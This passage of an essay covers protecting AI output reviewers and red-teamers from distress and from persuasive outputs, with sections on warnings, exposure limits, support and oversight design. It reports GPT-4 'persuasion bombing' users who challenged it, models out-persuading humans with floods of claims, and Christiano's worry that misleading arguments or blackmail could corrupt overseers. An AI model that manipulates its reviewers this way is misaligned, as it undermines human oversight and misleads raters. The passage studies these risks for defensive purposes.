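The same thing happens outside experiments. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) describes a diary study that Bridgland, Ella Moeck and Melanie Takarangi published that year. The study followed 261 people aged 17 to 25 for a week, and curiosity was their most common reason for viewing content with a warning, according to PsyPost's *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates*. Futurism's *Trigger Warning Have a Weird Effect on People, New Paper Finds* reports that about 90% said they still opened such content. People may not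 expect this of themselves. In *Students’ Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48% of students believed a warning would lead them to avoid the material.

If reviewers uncover images out of curiosity, a vague label such as "sensitive content" will tempt them to open the original. Simister (2024), in *Beyond the blur*, found that people uncovered images least often when the screen included a description of what the image contained. A label such as "photograph of a dead dog" may therefore protect a reviewer better than "disturbing image".

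The description should also be short. *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024) found that brief descriptions didn't make people more anxious than an ordinary warning screen, but detailed ones did. This is a reason to keep the summary behind a click, so that reviewers who can decide from the label don't have to read it. Most participants still uncovered the image after a brief description, so descriptions won't entirely remove the temptation to look.

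Reviewers may have seen thousands of similar images and be less curious than Instagram users, but they also have a professional reason to look. In the second Flinders filter experiment, half of those who chose unaltered images wanted to make accurate decisions. Reviewers who expect a penalty for mistakes will open the original even when the label is enough. An employer that wants them to stop early has to take responsibility for the resulting errors, as long as the reviewer followed the policy.

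### Giving reviewers a real choice

A warning that only announces what is coming leaves a reviewer with nothing to do but wait. In one experiment with 220 people, the picture appeared after five seconds whether or not the participant wanted to see it. A warning gives reviewers a real choice only if they can refuse the item without losing pay, missing a quota, lowering their accuracy score or having to explain a private reason. Scale AI said that it warned workers in advance and let them stop a task at any time, but whether they had a real choice depends on whether stopping had any of these consequences.

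There is limited evidence that avoiding some of the images helps. In the experiment with 263 people, those who uncovered every image didn't become significantly more anxious than those who left some covered. People who uncovered a larger share did report a greater rise in anxiety, but the correlation was only 0.14, meaning that the share uncovered accounts for about 2% of the variation between people. Because 95% of participants uncovered at least one image, the experiment provides little evidence about avoiding them altogether. People who felt upset may also have stopped looking, which would make the effect of looking seem smaller than it was.

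When a reviewer refuses an item, someone else usually has to review it. If five reviewers share the 150 originals in the example, each sees 30. If two of them refuse all of theirs, the other three see 50 each. The software should therefore stop sending originals to anyone who has reached their daily limit, even if the queue grows. It can also let reviewers exclude a category in advance, such as violence against children, so that they don't have to refuse each item.

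If nobody is willing to open an item, the employer can block it based on the summary. This is reasonable for training data, where losing one output matters little, but not for an appeal or a possible threat, so the employer needs a few people who have agreed to handle those.

### Sharing examples with colleagues and readers

Reviewers also expose one another to harmful outputs when they ask for a second opinion, write training guides or publish research. Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, offer advice for researchers who work with language, and a checklist called HarmCheck. Their advice on presenting examples has four parts:

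- Preview: warn readers at least a page before the first example, and describe the kind of harm.
- Distance: make it obvious that the example is not the writer's own view, for instance with a watermark or grey text. Replace slurs and group names with placeholders where the exact words don't matter.
- Disclaim: put a correction next to any false claim, and say where the claim came from if privacy allows.
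- Respect: remove names and other identifying details, and don't repeat demeaning terms for the people targeted.

Suppose a reviewer wants a colleague's opinion on the chatbot's note to the neighbours, which contains a slur and a veiled threat about their daughter. The reviewer can write, "Possible threat against a child, with a religious slur. Do we need to alert the urgent-response team?" and put the note behind a link. They shouldn't paste it into a group chat. They can replace the slur and the family's name with placeholders, but should keep the exact wording of the threat because the colleague has to judge it.

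The advice to add corrections is useful for outputs that aren't upsetting. A training guide that quotes a chatbot's wrong dose should give the right dose beside it. Kirk and colleagues cite research in which people became more likely to accept false headlines after seeing them, even when they knew the headlines were false.

Kirk and colleagues didn't test whether HarmCheck's advice reduces distress. They acknowledge that warnings can do harm but think the benefits of clear signposting probably outweigh the risks. In the meta-analysis, however, warnings neither reduced distress nor made people more likely to avoid the material. A colleague who has to give a second opinion can't skip the example anyway, so a good summary and placeholders probably matter more than the warning.

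The paper by Quaye and colleagues shows the advice in practice. It begins with a warning about violence, sexually explicit content and negative stereotypes. The researchers blurred the disturbing pictures and noted that these might still upset readers. Hannah Rose Kirk is a co-author, so the paper doesn't show that other researchers have taken up the advice, and it is unclear how many have.

### The order of items

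Employers also have to decide whether to group similar items and when in a shift to show the worst ones. None of the experiments described above compared different orders, so employers have only practitioners' advice and common sense to guide them.

Grouping similar items lets a reviewer keep one part of the policy in mind, and a single warning can cover the whole batch. That may be better than 20 separate warnings, since warning screens alone made people anxious. Red-teaming tools can also produce hundreds of near-identical outputs, and grouping lets one person decide them all after opening one or two. But 20 violent images in a row may be harder to bear than 20 spread over a day. They may also distort judgement if the last few seem mild compared with the first.

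Mixing spreads out the worst material, but reviewers never know when the next shocking item will come. A reasonable compromise is to group similar items into short batches, tell reviewers what each batch contains, and put ordinary work between batches. Reviewers can then choose when to start a difficult batch. To check whether working through a batch distorts judgement, an employer can place the same borderline items early in the batch for some reviewers and late for others, then compare their verdicts.

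Practitioners often advise against viewing graphic material at the end of the day or shortly before sleep. It seems sensible to put the worst items in the middle of a shift, when reviewers have settled in but still have time for other work before they go home. Tired reviewers may also make more mistakes, and mistakes often matter most on the worst items.

An employer could test this easily because its software already controls the order in which reviewers see items. As in the filter trial for small organisations, each reviewer could try both schedules, one with the worst items in the middle of the shift and one with the same number of them at random times.

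## Mental distance, pace of work and support

Filters, summaries and staged screens change what reviewers see. Employers can also teach reviewers to think about the material differently, change how the working day runs, or offer help afterwards. Mental techniques are the cheapest of these options, and guides for people who handle graphic material recommended one such technique for years before anyone tested it.

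### Imagining bulletproof glass

The Dart Center for Journalism and Trauma, which advises journalists on covering violence, suggests picturing a sheet of bulletproof glass between oneself and the screen. This is meant to create psychological distance and so weaken the reaction to the material. Distancing can work in other settings, such as when people recall personal memories. *No evidence of protection* cites a meta-analysis of 100 studies in which distancing reduced reactions such as anger and sadness by about half a standard deviation.

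To test the glass, the researchers randomly assigned 202 Mechanical Turk workers to moderate 32 images with or without imagining it. Sixteen images were clear violations, eight were disputed, and eight were ambiguous or neutral. The task and the measures of mood, anxiety and intrusions were much the same as in the Flinders filter experiments. The 100 people in the glass group first described how a very thick pane would look on their desk, and received a reminder between blocks of eight images.

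| Average result | No technique | Imagined glass |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in anxiety (scale from 6 to 24) | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Rise in negative mood (scale from 10 to 50) | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Fall in positive mood (scale from 10 to 50) | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Intrusions in five minutes | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Vividness of intrusions (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Distress from intrusions (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 4.3 |

The glass had no significant effect on anxiety, mood or the number of intrusions. The mood and anxiety results were about three to six times more likely if the glass made no difference than if it did. The glass group had 4% fewer intrusions, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 36% fewer to 44% more, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

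People in the glass group did rate their intrusions as significantly less vivid, unwanted and intrusive, though not significantly less distressing. But only people who had at least one intrusion could rate them, and judging by the reported statistics, about 80 people did so in the glass group, compared with 68 in the other. If the extra people had only faint intrusions, they would have lowered the glass group's averages even if the glass had no effect.

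The glass didn't make people feel further away, so the experiment doesn't show that distancing in general fails. Both groups already felt distant from the scenes, and one participant said they felt safe "because it's over a computer". In earlier laboratory work, imagining that a picture was moving away reduced emotional arousal, but nobody seems to have tried this with moderators.

Forty of the 100 people who imagined the glass said that it helped. Their anxiety rose by 6.2 points, compared with 3.7 for the 60 who said it didn't. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the people who found the images hardest to bear may have been more eager to believe that the glass helped. But as with the filters, people's opinions didn't reliably show whether it worked. *No evidence of protection* concludes that nobody should recommend the glass to moderators. I think a reviewer who already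 uses it needn't stop, since the experiment found no clear harm either. The test covered a single session, and only 13 participants had ever worked as moderators.

### Whether making decisions adds to the harm

Reviewers have to think about what a disturbing image means, which might strengthen their memory of it. *The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation* (2026) tested this in three experiments with 221 to 225 participants each. In the first two, one group made decisions about what the images showed and the other about their composition. In the third, the comparison group only looked at the images.

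The results did not support the worry. In the first experiment, people who judged the content had fewer intrusions, and rated them as less unwanted and less intense, than those who judged the composition. The second experiment found no difference between the same two tasks, so the apparent benefit may have been due to chance. In the third, negative mood rose more among people who only looked.

These results matter for reviewers who rate quality, such as the Copilot contractors who check photographs for visual defects. Their task is closer to judging composition than judging content, but there is no sign that this protects them. An employer also shouldn't expect to protect a trainee by having them watch while someone else decides. However, short experiments can't reproduce the pressure of a decision that affects a real user or the reviewer's own accuracy score.

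### Pleasant pictures during breaks

For *Awe Versus Aww* (2022), more than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented text posts. The researchers added pictures of baby animals or awe-inspiring landscapes to the moderators' breaks to test whether they reduced stress. The abstract reports that accumulated negative emotion probably cancelled out most of the effect. *No evidence of protection* describes a worse outcome, with a rise in stress and distress. One suggested explanation is that the pictures may have triggered compassion fatigue, the strain of repeatedly taking on other people's suffering.

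The experiment tested what to show people during a break, so it isn't evidence against breaks. It also found that the longer someone had worked as a moderator, the more strongly they reacted to the posts. If experience makes people more sensitive, studies of newcomers, including most of the experiments on filters and warnings, may understate the strain on long-serving reviewers.

### Playing the malicious user

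Red-teamers have an additional problem because they themselves get the model to produce harmful output. A red-teamer testing for racist content may study the coded language of white supremacists, write to the model as one of them, and keep changing the approach until it complies. They then document what the model produced and how they obtained it, and start again. *When Testing AI Tests Us* calls this "interactional labor" and argues that it can affect how people see themselves.

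One proposed mechanism is moral injury, the guilt or shame that can follow from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. The paper cites interviews in which red-teamers described guilt, nightmares and constant watchfulness. Some felt worse about themselves the better they became at the work. It also cites a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a virtual learner. They showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. Participants also showed some stress, though less, when she communicated only by text.

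The interviews make the strain plausible but don't show how common it is, and red-teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks. The interviews also don't separate the effect of playing the role from the effect of reading the results. Separating the two would take an experiment in which one group elicits harmful outputs and another only reads them.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* proposes strategies from other occupations whose work resembles parts of red-teaming, but does not test any of them on red-teamers. The last column of the table gives the nearest evidence from moderators or people doing moderation tasks.

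| Strategy | Borrowed from | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the role deliberately after a session and discussing how it felt | Actors | None |
| Seeing the work as part of a shared effort to protect people | Trauma therapists | None |
| Giving each person varied projects | Social workers | Recommended for moderators, but untested |
| Learning one's own warning signs and cutting exposure when they appear | Conflict photographers | None |
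| A ritual before and after viewing, such as imagining protective clothing or glass | Journalists and conflict photographers | The glass didn't reduce anxiety, negative mood or the number of intrusions |
| Regular reminders of good things people make with AI | Moderators | Pleasant pictures in breaks didn't reliably help |
| Resilience training | Moderators | Burnout stayed stable over a three-month programme |
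| Paid peer supporters | Moderators | Moderators who talked to colleagues reported less distress |

Actors call the practice of leaving a role "de-roling". A red-teamer could keep a separate username, computer profile and chat application for testing, and close all of them when the session ends. They could also think of the malicious user as a separate person whose methods they borrow. This might help those who worry that their skill reveals something sinister about them, and it takes little effort to try.

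Debriefing needs more care. Actors debrief by talking with colleagues about how it felt to play a part. Red-teamers could discuss which attacks worked and how it felt to succeed. Their confidentiality agreements usually cover the vulnerabilities they find but may not cover their feelings, so employers should state in writing that staff may talk about how they feel. These conversations should stay voluntary and shouldn't require anyone to describe the worst outputs again. British clinical guidelines advise against formal psychological debriefing as a way to prevent PTSD.

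The photographers' method is more systematic. Each person writes down how stress usually shows in their behaviour, emotions, outlook and body. For a red-teamer, the list might include drinking more, crying easily, doubting that the testing makes any difference, and sleeping badly. When several of these signs appear, the person reduces their exposure, so the list is useful only if the employer allows that.

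Organisations could also tell red-teamers which safety features resulted from their findings. Moderators said they felt most motivated when they knew they had helped someone, but few were told when they had. Developers already know which features came from red-teamers' findings, and sharing this wouldn't expose anyone to harmful content.

The evidence on resilience training is particularly thin. In the three-month programme, burnout and secondary trauma stayed about the same, and resilience scores fell slightly but remained in the normal range. Comparing scores before and after a programme can't show whether people would have deteriorated without it.

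### Hours of exposure and the rest of the job

Wellbeing companies increasingly emphasize the harm that comes from reviewers' working conditions rather than from the material itself. Zevo Health, which sells wellbeing services, argues in *The real risk in content moderation is not just exposure* (2026) that many employers "may be focused on the wrong lever". It bases this on the University of Washington study by Gauthier and colleagues, which concludes more cautiously that exposure alone doesn't explain the risk.

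Among the study's 166 international moderators, each extra daily hour of distressing content was associated with 0.27 more points on a 27-point depression scale. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.12 points fewer to 0.65 more. At the upper end, four extra hours a day would be associated with 2.6 more points, which would matter. The estimate for PTSD symptoms is also uncertain, because it comes from only the 90 moderators with a history of trauma. The results therefore don't rule out a real effect, and the narrow range of hours made one harder to detect.

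The method may also have hidden part of the effect. When Gauthier and colleagues estimated the link with hours, they held constant how many intrusions people had and how distressing these were. But longer hours could harm people by making intrusions more frequent or more distressing, and the estimate would then leave out that part of the harm.

Moderators rated 13 statements about workplace culture, such as "Wellness is part of my company's culture", for a total score between 13 and 91. A score ten points higher was associated with about 0.9 fewer points on the depression scale but had no clear association with PTSD symptoms. Moderators who had told fewer people about their job had more symptoms of both depression and PTSD. Secrecy may isolate people, which would be a reason to loosen confidentiality agreements. But depressed people also tend to withdraw and may judge their employer more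 harshly.

Frequent negative thoughts, such as "I am a failure", had the strongest association with depression, but such thoughts are part of being depressed, so this is less informative than it sounds. High stress and avoidant coping, such as drinking or giving up on a problem, were also associated with more symptoms. In the US sample, all three predicted symptoms three months later. That makes them reasonable targets for support, but it doesn't show that changing them would prevent illness.

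Spence and DeMarco found a clearer link with exposure in the Middlesex survey, perhaps because they asked how often moderators saw distressing content and the answers ranged from daily to never. Moderators who saw it daily scored 8.9 points higher on a secondary trauma scale (17 to 85) than those who saw it less than monthly or never. Those who saw it weekly or monthly scored about the same as the least exposed group. If exposure causes the difference, reducing it from daily to weekly might achieve most of the possible benefit.

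But the survey measured exposure to content that moderators themselves found distressing. A moderator who is already struggling may find more of the items in a queue distressing and so report more exposure. Neither study can settle how much exposure matters, but they suggest that an employer should limit exposure and improve the workplace. Neither supports removing a limit because the company has a good culture.

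### What the Middlesex survey found about support

The company that Spence and DeMarco surveyed offered its moderators a dedicated wellbeing service, and about 69% had used it at least occasionally. Users had significantly lower secondary trauma scores than non-users (*p* = 0.036), but the two groups did not differ significantly in distress or general wellbeing. Six in ten moderators said the service made them feel heard or valued, and 40% thought it improved their mental health.

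Middlesex University announced that the service had "made a real difference in improving their mental health". The survey can't show this, because it measured everyone only once. It can show how many people were distressed and whether service users were better or worse off than others at that moment, but not whether any difference arose before or after they used the service. The service may have reduced secondary trauma, or people with fewer symptoms may have been more willing to use it. Conversely, if the most distressed moderators were the most likely to seek help, the service could be effective even if its users looked no better off than anyone else.

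The evidence for the difference in secondary trauma is also weak. It was one of nine associations the researchers tested in the same analysis, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. Their earlier, anonymous survey found no significant association between using services and mental health.

Concern about confidentiality was much more strongly associated with distress. Nearly a third of moderators were at least somewhat worried about it, and those who were scored worse on all three measures. Distress may make people more suspicious, but an employer can remove a real cause for concern by hiring an outside provider, keeping managers from learning who attends, and explaining the legal exceptions to confidentiality.

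The university's press release also recommends structured meetings straight after distressing incidents, in which staff discuss their feelings at length. It presents these meetings as an example of problem-focused coping, which means acting on the source of stress. Moderators who used problem-focused coping had less distress, but the paper doesn't report a test of such meetings, and talking about feelings at length is closer to emotion-focused coping. The paper contradicts itself on emotion-focused coping, linking it with lower distress in one sentence and higher distress in another.

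An employer could learn more by introducing a new service gradually. It could randomly choose half of its teams to start now and have the rest start in three months. Just before the second group starts, it could compare the two groups' symptoms. Everyone would get the service, and the comparison would not depend on who chose to use it.

### Choices for the employer

No trial has established how many hours of disturbing material a day are safe, but Gauthier and colleagues recommend a daily limit. The limit should count the difficult material as well as time at the screen, and the employer has to lower the quota to match, or reviewers will see the same number of items in less time.

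The difference between daily and weekly exposure gives some support to rotation. An employer could have five people each take the violent queue one day a week instead of giving it to one person every day. Spence and DeMarco recommend rotating types of content and requiring breaks, but their survey tested neither. Rotation also gives each person less practice with difficult cases and exposes more people, some of whom may react badly to even a little, so it makes most sense among volunteers.

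No trial evidence supports giving reviewers the right to refuse an item. The case for it is mainly ethical, and the right also protects reviewers whose reactions an employer can't predict, such as someone who recently lost a child. The evidence that people value counselling is stronger than the evidence that it prevents illness, so employers should provide it but not treat it as permission to expose reviewers to more harmful content. Counselling must also be available to contractors, who often lack health insurance.

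All of these measures depend on staffing. If a queue contains 120 hours of disturbing material a day and each person can review it for at most three hours, the employer needs 40 reviewers. If 10% are usually away, it needs 45, and if it also lowers the limit to two hours, it needs 67. The reviewers also need other work for the rest of the day. An employer with only 40 reviewers and a three-hour limit will have to let the queue grow or ask someone to exceed the limit whenever a reviewer is ill or refuses an item.

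In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by US moderators. The settlement also required weekly individual coaching with a licensed counsellor for moderators who saw graphic material daily, monthly group sessions, and an appointment by the next working day for anyone who needed one urgently. Facebook also had to offer tools for viewing material in black and white. In the later Flinders experiment, *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, neither greyscale nor blur kept anxiety from rising.

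European Union law applies more widely. A 1989 directive requires employers to assess risks to workers' health, avoid them where possible, and put measures that protect everyone ahead of those that protect individuals. On that principle, reducing the harmful material that reaches reviewers takes priority over teaching them to cope with it. A 1990 directive on screen work requires employers to check for risks of mental stress and to plan the day so that breaks or other activities interrupt screen time. Neither directive limits the hours a reviewer can spend on disturbing material. Both work through national laws that mainly protect employees, so freelance raters in the EU may not be covered, and most contractors who review for European companies from other continents will not be.

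## Protecting the reviewer's judgement from persuasive outputs

Exposure limits and counselling address distress, but an output that upsets nobody can still harm a reviewer. In the earlier example, a rater believed and approved a confident answer that gave the wrong dose of a medicine, and the model could then learn the same error. Training on many such ratings rewards a model for being convincing rather than correct, so later raters will probably see more such answers. Triage is unlikely to help, because a classifier for violence or hate speech would not flag them.

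In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK AI Security Institute, Anna Gausen defines influence as convincing a person to do, believe or feel something they otherwise wouldn't. An automated test can show that an output contains persuasive arguments, but not whether they work, because that depends on who reads them, for how long and in what setting. Measuring influence therefore takes experiments with people.

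### How persuasive current models are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, totalling 18,978 conversations, that compared models with skilled human persuaders. The preprint comes mainly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which it was. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

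| Persuader | Preparation | Rise in agreement compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the topics and did about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
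| AI models | Instructions to persuade by giving information | About 13 points |

The coaching showed debaters how the researchers had instructed the AI and what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but didn't significantly improve their results. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

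In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Models can therefore change what people do as well as what they say they believe, at least when little money is at stake.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable factual claims also fell, from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Because length, speed and the number of claims all changed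 together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered most.

The number of claims mattered more than their accuracy. Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People could also barely tell when a persuader was misleading them. The correlation between the share of false claims and the feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up was 0.05. This is a good reason not to tell raters to trust their gut when they judge factual answers.

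Reviewers could be harder to persuade than these participants because they know they are reading AI outputs and their job is to look for mistakes. Most outputs also come from models that have not been instructed to persuade. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so knowing the source may offer little protection.

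Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. That is reassuring about a reviewer's long-term beliefs, but not about approvals, which take effect the same day. Nobody knows whether the effect builds up in someone who reads persuasive outputs every working day.

Models also differ in how persuasive they are. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 people and found that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. An employer that changes the model under review should therefore test its reviewers' accuracy again.

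### When reviewers argue with the model

When a reviewer checks an answer by asking the model to defend it, the model has another chance to persuade them. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies to people who questioned its recommendation.

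The replies escalated in three stages. GPT-4 first added statistics and other information supporting its original conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. After further challenges, it combined a wider range of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the consultant. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

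*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, possibly because 244 people took part in the wider experiment and 72 of them tried to check the answers. More importantly, Walsh doesn't report how many people accepted a wrong recommendation because of these replies, so the study is better evidence of how GPT-4 argued than of how often it persuaded people. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

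Chatbots sometimes abandon a correct answer as soon as a user objects, so a reviewer can't learn much from whether the model keeps its answer when challenged. They need evidence from somewhere else, such as a company's accounts or the text of the law.

### Low-bandwidth oversight

The most radical protection is to make each input too small to carry a persuasive argument. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed this as part of a plan for supervising very capable AI systems, in which an overseer splits a large task among copies of itself. He worried that an input such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat could corrupt one copy, which might then corrupt others.

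A high-bandwidth overseer can read whatever fits into the time available, while a low-bandwidth overseer can read only inputs from a limited set and passes anything longer to other copies of itself without looking at it. If the set is small enough, the designers can work out in advance how the overseer would respond to every possible input and remove any that would mislead it.

The number of possible inputs grows very quickly with length. With *k* symbols to choose from, there are *kⁿ* different messages of length *n*.

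| Input | Calculation | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ten yes-or-no answers (10 bits) | 2¹⁰ | 1,024 |
| Two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10,000² | 10⁸ |
| 1,000 characters, using 26 letters and a space | 27¹⁰⁰⁰ | About 10¹⁴³¹ |

A person could check all 1,024 sets of answers in about 17 hours at one minute each. Checking 10⁸ inputs at one per second would take just over three years without a break, which is feasible if many people or computers share the work. Checking 10³⁰ inputs would take about 32 trillion years even at a billion per second, and nobody could check every possible page of text. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably wouldn't.

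Suppose the output is a long, confident argument for giving a child an unusually high dose of a medicine. Reviewers could judge it without any of them reading the argument:

1. The first reviewer sees only the name of the medicine and the child's age group, and looks up the maximum dose.
2. The second sees two numbers, the recommended dose and the maximum, and says which is larger.
3. The third sees only the title of the study that the answer cites, and checks whether it exists.
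4. The last sees "dose above maximum: yes; study exists: no", and rejects the output.

The last reviewer's input has only four possible values, which leaves no room for rhetoric, but the value shown could still be false. If the software that extracts the dose copies the wrong number, all four people will do their jobs correctly and still reach the wrong decision. Checking the possible inputs shows that none of them can manipulate the reviewer, but it doesn't show that the one on the screen is true, so somebody still has to compare a sample of the extracted details with the original.

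An employee also remembers previous pieces of work, whereas Christiano's overseer can start each one afresh. Checking forms individually therefore wouldn't cover the effect of reading them one after another. Someone who reads 100 forms, each with 1,024 possible values, could see any of about 10³⁰¹ sequences.

### Whether small judgements add up

The main objection to showing reviewers only fragments is that they may be unable to judge hard questions. Someone limited to a finite set of inputs could in principle be replaced by a table listing their answer to each one. If no combination of such tables could do a task, reviewers limited in this way can't do it either. They also can't use the unspoken knowledge that people rely on when they see something whole. A translator, for example, would do worse with isolated pairs of words than with a full sentence.

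Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the objection further in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. He calls an organisation in which each person handles only a fragment of the task a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. The system may produce good Chinese, but the man can't use it to say what he wants for dinner. Similarly, honest reviewers can't stop a system from being dishonest if none of them understands what it is doing.

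Yudkowsky criticised the general idea of splitting work among many limited agents. He asks how people who each work for one day, long enough to learn algebra but not calculus, could together invent an advanced method for training neural networks. If they did it by following steps they didn't understand, their good intentions wouldn't affect how anyone used the result. The objection is stronger when each agent sees only a few words.

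Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He replied that systems go wrong because of particular pressures in how people build and train them, so the aim is to combine small judgements without adding such pressures. He thought the disagreement was about how far thinking can be divided into parts, and wanted to settle it by experimenting on simple tasks.

Christiano has also described a game that shows how the division might work. Two players disagree about what is in a picture that the judge can't see. One says it is a cat because it has pointed ears, then supports this with a simpler claim about the lines that form one ear, and so on. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and the judge looks at that pixel. He played three rounds and thought the honest player could win quite easily.

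A picture is a favourable case because every claim about it eventually depends on pixels that the judge can check. It is unclear what the judge could check for a claim that a business plan is prudent or that a reply to a bereaved person is kind. It is also unclear whether 10⁸ inputs are safe, or whether the method would be affordable, since one page might need hundreds of small judgements. For now, low-bandwidth review is most practical where the policy already consists of narrow factual questions. There, it closely resembles the fixed-field form that an employer might use for summaries.

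### Showing arguments for both sides

A milder measure lets reviewers read whole arguments but also gives them the opposing case. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested this with 192 people in *Confirmation bias* (2025). Each person answered four difficult questions, each with two possible answers, covering contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. They gave an initial answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Half of them first read a model-written argument for each answer.

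The researchers gave each participant four questions, chosen so that the model's own answer was right for exactly three. They also told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants before using the model | 55% |
| After a conversation only | 69% |
| After both arguments and a conversation | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but it made people more cautious about the model's answer. On average, someone who began at 50% confidence in that answer would have risen to about 74% after reading both arguments, compared with 83% without them. People who had read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong and no less accurate when it was right.

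The researchers hadn't planned the separate analysis of wrong answers, so it needs replicating, but it covers the cases that matter most in review. Anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 75%, better than either group, and caught none of the mistakes.

Few outputs have exactly two possible answers. For the rest, an employer could have a second model write the best case against approval and show it next to the original. The two should be about the same length, since reviewers might otherwise favour one just because it makes more claims. Reviewers also need to know that the second model was told to object, or they may reject good outputs because an objection exists.

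### Checking outside the conversation

Walsh recommends that people check facts outside the chat. A reviewer could work from a fixed transcript, so that the model can't respond to their doubts. This would prevent the escalation that the consultants faced, but the reviewer would lose the chance to question the model, which can help expose its errors. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations after which participants answered correctly although the model's own answer had been wrong. In 40 of them, participants had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model had given the right answer during the conversation.

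An employer can keep some of this benefit by having one person question the model and another make the decision. The decision-maker would read the contradictions but not the model's appeals to the questioner. Separating the roles may also reduce longer-term influence. Gausen reports a month-long trial with 3,500 people in which participants sought more companionship from AI even as they enjoyed it less. Red-teamers who talk to the same model for weeks might become similarly attached, though the trial didn't study them.

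Checking outside the chat isn't enough if the reviewer has already accepted the answer. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 similar questions each. They read GPT-4's answer and explanation for a question, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

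The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In both groups, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They may have become surer of the conclusion whenever they confirmed any part of the explanation. Offering 39 of the participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this.

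Ten other people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen it, but two others scored only 50% and 58%. The group was too small to show that working without the answer is better, and the researchers hadn't assigned people to it at random. Still, these results suggest that reviewers could do their own research before seeing the AI's answer.

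Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 25 wrong. A reviewer who is right 73% of the time answers them without seeing the model's answers. If the two make unrelated mistakes, the reviewer will disagree with about 18 of the 25 wrong answers and 20 of the 75 right ones. A second reviewer can then concentrate on those 38 disagreements, but the other seven or so mistakes will get through. In practice, more would probably get through, because people and models tend to find the same questions hard.

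### Shorter and plainer outputs

Reviewers often don't need the model's account of why its answer is good. The review screen can show the answer and its sources but leave out praise for the reader, expressions of confidence and claims that the model has double-checked its work. If the reasoning matters, as in a mathematical proof, the reviewer can record a verdict on the answer before opening the explanation. A reviewer who then changes the verdict should name the step or fact responsible and say how they checked it.

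The experiment that limited the AI's messages gives this approach some indirect support, since shorter messages with fewer claims were less persuasive. But even the limited AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters on average, so shortening an output reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Some alignment researchers have also proposed limiting how long, and in what ways, people interact with newly trained models.

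Another option is to rewrite the output in neutral language. Walsh suggests asking the model for an academic style instead of a confident narrative. I expect this to help less than cutting the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI used fewer strongly emphatic words than the human persuaders did, and controlling for such words didn't reduce its advantage. A list of 37 calmly worded claims may still overwhelm a reviewer. Rewriting can also remove details that reviewers need, as softened paraphrases of hateful text do, and it makes tone impossible to rate.

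### Training reviewers to resist manipulation

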